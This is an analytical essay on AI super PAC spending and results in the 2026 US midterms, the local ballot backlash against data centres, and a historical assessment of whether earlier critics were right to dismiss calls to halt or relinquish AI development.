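In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running in a crowded Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores had been far from the lead and that the attack boosted his campaign.

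Bores lost in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The opponents of regulation could count this as a victory, and other politicians may have taken it as a warning. But the opponents had spent little more than half as much as Bores's supporters, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's voters did not reject AI safety, even if the advertisements hurt Bores.

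Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised AI safety advocates and that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Many of the objectors worked in the industry that had been expected to oppose the advocates of restraint.

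### What the money achieved in November

The table compares the two networks after the midterm elections of 3 November. The totals and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
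| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

The published totals vary because they count different things. The two networks' figures add up to at least $117 million, while Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million spent by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker leaves out races for governor, such as Florida's, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Public First's own total may also include work other than supporting candidates. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in 2025, the figure often quoted for it, but *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that its main committee's official filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly.

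Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending on races had gone to contested general elections. The critics he interviewed attributed this to the networks realising how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and influence their views on AI. Both explanations may be true.

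Supporting a safe candidate can still buy access without guaranteeing agreement. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, won the governorship but ended up supporting state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

The network's preferred candidate lost the close general election on which it spent the most. Stan reports that two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Much of the money arrived in the last weeks, when the seat already looked in danger, so Graham's defeat does not show that AI money repelled voters.

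### AI and the national swing to the Democrats

Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, winning Senate races in Texas and in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. CBS News (2026) found that only 38% of voters approved of Trump in early exit polls, and that most thought attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that around four in ten voters in a survey of about 80,000 said they had voted to express opposition to Trump.

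Comparing candidates on both sides of the AI dispute is a better way to separate the effect of their AI positions from that of party. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. In Alabama, the Republican Rhett Marques lost to a Democrat after Public First had spent $960,000 on him in his primary. In Florida, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, kept his seat. If a candidate's position on AI had mattered most, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. The races are few, but party seems to have mattered more than AI policy.

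Exit polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered, depending on the question.

| What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
| Whether the cost of living was a factor | About 90% called it a major factor |
| Which of six issues was the most important | Economy 39%, democracy 33%, with AI not among the options |
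| What drove their vote | 1% named AI, the lowest of any option |

The 56% comes from an NBC exit poll reported in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, and the cost-of-living figure comes from CBS News. A question that lets people call every issue a major factor cannot show which one decided their vote. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a Romanian report, gives the NBC results for the six issues. The 1% comes from Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). His party had an interest in playing down an issue that hurt it, but the low figure fits the evidence that few people expect AI to affect their lives a great deal.

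AI may still have helped the Democrats slightly. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a new data centre in their community chose Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still predominantly voted for their own party. Some Democratic voters may also have disliked data centres partly because Trump promoted them, so the link does not show that data centres changed votes.

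### The data-centre backlash

The local ballot measures are easier to interpret because voters were deciding directly on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures in ten states and reports that voters favoured new limits in 40 of them. Other reports give totals of up to 46, partly because they use different lists. According to Mills, voters approved restrictions or statements of opposition in 27 of the 40 and rejected proposals to help construction in the other 13. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the same *Newsweek* discussion that he saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

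The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where about three-quarters of voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the review. A data centre was already under construction in the town, and officials warned that Harwood might lose the tax revenue.

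Hostility to data centres had been growing for more than a year. According to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), local opponents had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion between March and June 2025. Ohio had more of the 2026 measures than any other state, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) found that people there complained mainly about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy. A company could address several of those complaints by paying for its own power station or building elsewhere. The backlash therefore gives advocates of restraint allies against new construction, but those allies may drop their opposition once their bills stop rising.

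The measures also do little to limit AI development. Many apply only to sites above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days. A site just below 25 megawatts could run nearly 25,000 H100s, enough to train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. So few delays are hard to reconcile with the $98 billion estimate, which probably counts projects that opponents stopped without a formal ban. With or without a ban, developers can often move to another town.

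Even so, voters turned against the industry in a way that the backlash objection did not anticipate. Trump had repeatedly argued that the United States must beat China in AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes says that this message "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on data-centre projects until the state had more thorough rules. Her election was the closest the elections came to testing a call for a halt, though her moratorium would cover data-centre projects and not research.

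### What the opposition cost the advocates

The timing of the opposition suggests that even modest regulation is enough to provoke it. The industry fought SB 1047, which would have let development continue, and attacked Bores over a law on safety standards. Senator Sanders introduced his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence only in September 2026, after the primaries in which Leading the Future did most of its campaigning, so nobody knows how much the industry would spend against politicians who campaign for a halt. It would probably spend more, since a halt threatens far more revenue than a duty to publish safety plans.

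A separate question is whether speaking out did more harm than silence would have. The earlier inequality for deciding whether a campaign is worthwhile includes backlash in *H*, the harm a failed campaign causes. When SB 1047 failed, California was left without the law, as it would have been if Wiener had never proposed it. A year later he obtained a weaker law, and in November 2026 he won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Bores lost his race, but the RAISE Act remained. On this record *H* looks fairly small, at least for campaigns that asked for moderate rules.

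The fight did hurt advocates in other ways. Public First's $63 million could have paid for a lot of safety research, and that forgone research counts under *C*, the good that the same effort would have done elsewhere. The fight also gave the industry a reason to build a lasting political organisation. UA.News reports that Leading the Future plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign. A federal law overriding state rules would be a much larger loss, because it could leave advocates with less than they started with. Congress had not passed one by the midterms.

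The hardest effect to measure is the laws that politicians never proposed. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, argues that the network wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. If it succeeded with some of them, no bill or vote would show it. The threat to end a politician's career looks less credible since November, when Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat even though the cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $64 million trying to keep him out.

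The industry can prevent new federal rules without winning elections. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A determined minority can therefore block a law that most voters want. This would help the companies even more in a fight over a halt, because they could continue to build as long as the existing rules stayed in place.

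## Testimony and counterfactuals: did the world change, or were the objections mistaken?

When Joy's critics wrote, no AI industry was rich enough to fight a halt, but there were also no huge data centres for inspectors to look for. If restraint seems more feasible now, the world may have changed, or the critics may have misjudged the world they lived in. Restraint may also still be as unworkable as they said. Dates help to decide between these explanations, because the critics can be excused for missing a change that nobody could have foreseen in 2005, but not one that was already under way.

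### What changed, and when

The dates and judgements in this table are rough.

| Condition | 2000–2010 | 2026 | Main period of change | Foreseeable in 2005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for leading AI | Usually ordinary computers | Tens of thousands of special chips | 2012–2020 | Only if AI had to learn from vast experience |
| Makers of the most advanced chips | More than twenty companies at the start | Three | 2002–2018 | Yes, from the rising cost of factories |
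| Groups able to build advanced AI | None yet, in theory any skilled team | A few companies | From about 2020 | Hardly |
| Visibility of the danger | Thought experiments | Break-ins by AI agents | 2022–2026 | In outline, but not the date |
| Government interest | Very little | High, mostly in winning | 2017–2023 | Yes, if AI worked |
| Money at stake | Little | Very large | 2022–2026 | Yes, and the critics predicted it |

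Until about 2012, researchers could train a leading AI system on hardware that a student could afford, so Joy's critics had few examples of AI that needed conspicuous equipment. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, took about six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 600,000 times as much compute.

Anyone who expected AI to learn from experience, as people do, could have predicted that only the owners of enormous machines would be able to build it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey that first appeared in 2013, cites two estimates of the human brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 managed about 10¹⁶. Sotala and Yampolskiy inferred that cheap hardware might be abundant by the time somebody wrote the software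 for AGI, which could then spread very quickly. But those estimates are for running a mind, not training one. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that learns for thirty years performs between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. Although operations in a brain and in a computer are not strictly comparable, the fastest machine of 2012 would have needed about four months for the lower figure and three centuries for the higher one.

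Few of the people worried about AI expected it to learn that way. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 discussion between Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Luke Muehlhauser, and three sceptics of their strategy. The sceptics were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks, which turned out to be the approach that needed the data centres, had lost out. He had an older kind in mind, but Steinhardt corrected him, saying that nothing in the field was more popular.

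The concentration of chipmaking was easier to foresee. Each generation of factories cost more than the last, and companies had been dropping out for years. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in chips depended on a few expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Their survey came out nearly eight years before the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite Anthony Berglas, who had proposed making new processors less powerful and destroying existing ones. He later told them he no longer thought this could work, so opinion did not move only towards restraint.

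Sotala and Yampolskiy gave conflicting accounts of how visible AI research would be. They wrote that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. On the next page they repeated the usual view that AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and be much harder to detect. The evidence available in 2013 supported either view, which is a reason not to judge people too harshly for choosing one of them ten years earlier.

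### Waiting for a Sputnik

A careful observer could have expected some event to make the danger visible. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make the possibility of AGI obvious to the public and to officials. Goertzel and Pitt warned that AGI might follow soon after, while a treaty would take much longer to negotiate. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came close to being that event. Four years later, the American and Chinese governments have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents but not on any limit to development, so the warning about timing looks sound.

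In the 2013 conversation, Amodei suggested that everyone would take AI seriously once they agreed it was imminent. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he saw people failing to take it seriously and preferred to assume that they would keep failing. Amodei's prediction has held up better so far, though people have taken AI seriously as a prize to compete for as well as a danger.

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky also said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's ability to cope if AI caused a series of disasters, each somewhat larger than the last. He did not expect this, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after an AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. The break-ins of 2026 look somewhat like the beginning of such a series. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so he may still be right that the early accidents will give too little warning of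 the last one.

### Proposals for a halt before 2022

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, later asked for examples of people who had favoured something like a pause before 2022. One person cited Joy's essay and recalled that Joy had debated it with Kurzweil, Moravec and others in front of about 500 people at an event hosted by Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program.

Other proposals had appeared in between, mostly from people outside the small group that worried about AI full time. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who wanted AGI research to stop, and a paper by Weng and others that considered banning AGI permanently or until society had found a way to live with it. They thought the most detailed proposal was possibly Grant Wilson's, for a treaty under which experts would decide when a line of research had reached a "reasonable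 level of concern" and governments would then have to regulate it or even temporarily prohibit it. Someone looking for a moratorium to support could therefore have found one.

Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable, because nobody had ever given up a general, multi-use technology "for good" and they saw no theoretical reason to expect it. Requiring permanence set a very strict standard. McKibben had pointed out that China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. They replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Historians dispute how far Japan abandoned guns, but if the traditional story is right, it held back from using them for about two centuries. A halt of that length would have satisfied most people who feared AI.

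The two viewed regulation much more favorably, and they counted Wilson's temporary prohibitions as regulation. They noted that governments had successfully regulated many technologies, and they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. By 2013, a writer at MIRI could reject relinquishment while supporting a temporary ban as a form of regulation.

They also argued that AGI deserved study even if it was unlikely to arrive soon, just as people study asteroids although the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next hundred years is probably below 0.1%. The same argument would have justified studying relinquishment, even if it was very unlikely to succeed. In the conversation that October, Muehlhauser said in an aside that various safer approaches would open up if someone could "convince the whole world to stop building AI". The discussion then returned to how much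 longer those approaches would take.

### Grace's essay and the replies

In December 2022, Grace objected that people ambitious enough to think they might design a perfectly good superintelligence considered it delusional to try to coordinate a halt to the dangerous kind. She was not certain that anyone should slow AI down. Her main point was that people should give the idea a decent amount of thought before dismissing it.

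Much of her case used nothing that Joy's critics lacked. In one of her games, building AI costs a player 1, and if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. The expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so this is a stag hunt, and anyone could have worked it out in 2000.

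In her second, more surprising example, AGI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who puts everything into safety gives up a 50% chance of winning, but half the benefit of that safety work reaches the rival. With the other numbers Grace chose, the player should still put everything into safety, because making the rival's victory safer is worth more than winning unsafely. Grace said her models were probably not very good, but they do show that the advice to race depends on numbers that the people giving it had seldom written down.

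She also suspected that people tend to treat any force above zero as overwhelming, so they assume that a temporary halt gains no time and that a rule some projects escape is worthless. This describes Yudkowsky's 2006 argument fairly well, since he inferred that stopping AI was impossible from the claim that somebody would eventually build it. It is less fair to Bostrom, who said that an imperfect ban could be enough for some technologies.

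Other parts of her evidence were new. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and nobody had a comparable survey in 2000. She also found that drivers and other strangers readily shared her worry, though one reader replied that friends and family thought such talk was crazy. These are only anecdotes, but the polls since 2023 mostly support her.

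Her essay also quotes a full version of the backlash objection, which the replies to Joy lack. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought an attempt to slow AGI research by regulation would fail because politicians, voters, lobbyists and businesses all like the jobs and cures that research brings. He added that it would make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace replied that many researchers were worried too, and that people outside the safety community could make the case instead. By July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies had signed a call for pacing, so Byrnes seems to have been wrong about many researchers and voters, though he was right to expect trouble from lobbyists.

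Several critics accepted much of her reasoning but still doubted the policy. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, warned that chips and methods would keep improving during a slowdown, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. He also expected restrictions to fall hardest on the companies that took safety seriously. His first point is a good reason to restrict chips and research as well as large training runs. The second problem would come from a badly designed rule, but lobbying may well produce one.

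A reviewer who had read an early draft of Grace's essay called it very influential and said that he and many others had changed their strategies around the time it appeared. But it came out three weeks after ChatGPT, so nobody can tell how much of the change it caused. The same reviewer worried about who advocates were allying with. Complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation win support for slowing AI, but they would also count against many useful technologies.

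### Yudkowsky's change of position

In a March 2023 essay for *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed a strategy very close to the one he had called impossible in 2006. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a ceiling on training compute that would come down as methods improved. He also wanted governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even at the risk of war.

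He did not say in the essay whether his earlier judgement had been right at the time, but he gave two reasons that bear on the question. First, he thought safety research was decades behind and that continuing would kill everyone. Second, friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they suggested not building the thing. This gave him a little hope, because it was saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of talking to the industry.

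The first reason is that Yudkowsky had lost faith in the alternative to restraint, which was making AI friendly in time. In the inequality used earlier to judge a campaign, *C* stands for the good that the same effort would do elsewhere. With that faith gone, *C* was close to zero, so even a campaign with a tiny chance of success was worth attempting. He could therefore have changed his advice by 2023 even if he still thought a halt was as unlikely as he had in 2006.

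The second reason does concern feasibility, and it is harder to classify. People may have responded sensibly because they had just seen what ChatGPT could do, or they might have said much the same in 2006 if anyone had asked them. One recollection suggests that Yudkowsky had misjudged them. A researcher remembers suggesting to him in July 2021 that dangerous research might become embarrassing to do, and thinks he answered that human psychology does not work that way. The researcher now disagrees, since people already look down on attempts to engineer human genes. Human psychology did not change between 2021 and 2023, so if Yudkowsky did say this, later events suggest he was wrong at the time, although a half-remembered remark is weak evidence.

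His change of position is therefore limited evidence that circumstances changed, and little evidence that he came to think his old argument was bad. Citing his call for a shutdown as an admission of error goes beyond what he wrote.

### The case that the world changed

This explanation is the most generous to the critics. It has four premises:

1. In the 2000s, leading AI ran on ordinary computers, so the critics had good reason to think that inspectors could not find dangerous research.
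2. Between 2012 and 2020, leading AI came to need equipment that few companies could make and few could afford.
3. From late 2022, ChatGPT and then a series of accidents persuaded many voters and some officials that the danger was real.
4. A halt needs both inspectors who can find violations and governments that want to stop, so it was out of reach before these changes and may be within reach now.

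The first three premises are well supported. The fourth assumes that the only choice in 2005 was between an enforced ban and doing nothing. No one could build dangerous AI then, so nobody needed to enforce a ban yet. The useful question was whether to prepare for one, and preparation did not require large data centres or a worried public. On this view, the critics were right about immediate enforcement but applied their conclusion to relinquishment as a whole.

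### The case that the objections were mistaken when made

A harsher explanation holds that the critics should have known better:

1. They claimed that people would not give up a valuable technology and that rivals would always carry on.
2. The ozone treaty contradicted the first claim, and published game theory showed that the second held only under certain conditions.
3. They demanded near-certain success from a ban but accepted long odds for their own plans.
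4. Their dismissal of relinquishment was therefore unsound, whatever happened later.

The second premise is right about the sweeping claims, but a critic can overstate a case and still reach a reasonable conclusion. The premise does not refute hedged claims such as Bostrom's "probably" and the Singularity Institute's "difficult to enforce." James Hughes, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, also pointed out a practical problem that studying precedents would not have solved, which was that AGI research had no clear line between safe and dangerous work. Governments could ban biological weapons and still allow vaccines, but in 2005 nobody could have written an equivalent exception for AI.

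The third premise is Grace's. Yudkowsky's answer to it was that a very hard task for a few willing people may be a better bet than an easier one that requires governments to agree. This answer was reasonable in 2006. It looks worse today partly because we know the task was harder than its supporters hoped, though hindsight bias probably exaggerates how obvious that was. But the critics put little work into the comparison, which is difficult to excuse. They estimated the chance of a successful ban without examining past attempts in any detail, and that was a failure regardless of how AI turned out.

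### The case that restraint is still infeasible

If restraint is still impossible, the critics were right and there is no change to explain. Supporters of this view can point out that neither the United States nor China has offered to stop, that companies have paused only for weeks or months, and that a halt would have to restrict ever smaller amounts of compute as methods improve. Far more money is also at stake. Kurzweil and More based much of their case on the benefits of the new technologies, and those benefits are a greater obstacle to restraint now than when they wrote.

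This argument is serious and cannot be refuted from the record up to December 2026, but it supports the critics less than it seems to. No government has yet attempted a halt, so the forecast that one would fail is still untested. The obstacle has also changed. Frontier developers are now easy to identify, and a halt is unlikely mainly because governments and companies do not want one. A critic who predicted failure because nobody could find the violators would have given the wrong reason, even if the prediction proved correct. The reason matters because governments can change their minds, but they could do little about a technology that anyone could build at home.

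The critics may yet be right about permanent relinquishment, for their original reason. If falling compute requirements eventually bring dangerous AI within reach of ordinary hardware, inspectors will have been able to detect frontier AI for only a few decades. The critics did not foresee that period, but it would not prove them wrong about permanent relinquishment.

### What an earlier attempt could have achieved

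In 2005, preparation had better prospects than a campaign for an immediate ban, which would almost certainly have failed. Such a campaign would have had few listeners, no government support and no definition of the research to be banned.

Research would have been the cheapest part. A few people could have studied how inspectors had worked under older treaties, or why scientists kept to the moratorium on recombinant DNA. MIRI published its study of Asilomar in 2015, but the same work was possible ten years earlier. Researchers might also have noticed the concentration of chipmaking sooner and asked what it would mean if AI came to depend on chips. A rule on chips would have been premature in 2005, however, because it would mostly have inconvenienced people who played video games.

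Norms might have been more useful. Grace suggests that laboratories agree in advance on what to do in specific future situations, as the biologists did at Asilomar. Such promises are easiest to make when nobody has to give anything up, and in 2005 today's leading AI companies either did not exist or had no advanced AI to protect. The promises may also be easy to break, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its pledge to pause. A norm the whole profession had held for twenty years might have been harder to drop than one company's policy, but this is a guess.

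The argument for early treaty work comes from Goertzel and Pitt's warning about timing. Thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. At that pace, an effort that began with Joy's essay would have produced an AI treaty in 2013, and one that began with ChatGPT would produce it in 2035. A finished treaty by 2013 was unlikely, because the ozone negotiators had measurements of real damage and nobody negotiating over AI before then would have had any. But a tested draft, and some diplomats who understood it, would still have saved time after 2022.

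### What it might have cost

The obvious drawback of studying restraint is that it would have taken people away from Friendly AI. The group was so small that moving two or three of them would have diverted a noticeable share of its effort. Given what they knew in 2005, that would have been a real sacrifice.

The path they took also did harm. Grace, crediting the blogger Scott Alexander, observes that many people from the safety community went on to work on AI capabilities, and that some ran companies doing that work. Concern about AI thus led some people to join the race that this concern was meant to prevent. An early norm against building dangerous systems might have kept some of them out of that work, or they might have ignored it for the reasons they gave later, chiefly that someone careful should be leading.

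More dangerously, a campaign might have led governments to pursue AI instead of giving it up, because advocates of a treaty would have had to convince them that AI could give its owner overwhelming power. James Miller, another writer in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, feared that a country losing a race to AGI might launch a nuclear attack to avoid coming second. A defence ministry that believed the warning in 2005 might also have started a large secret programme years before companies started theirs. Quietly studying old treaties and inspection methods carried much less of this risk than a public campaign, and it would not have needed the public's attention or any government's consent.
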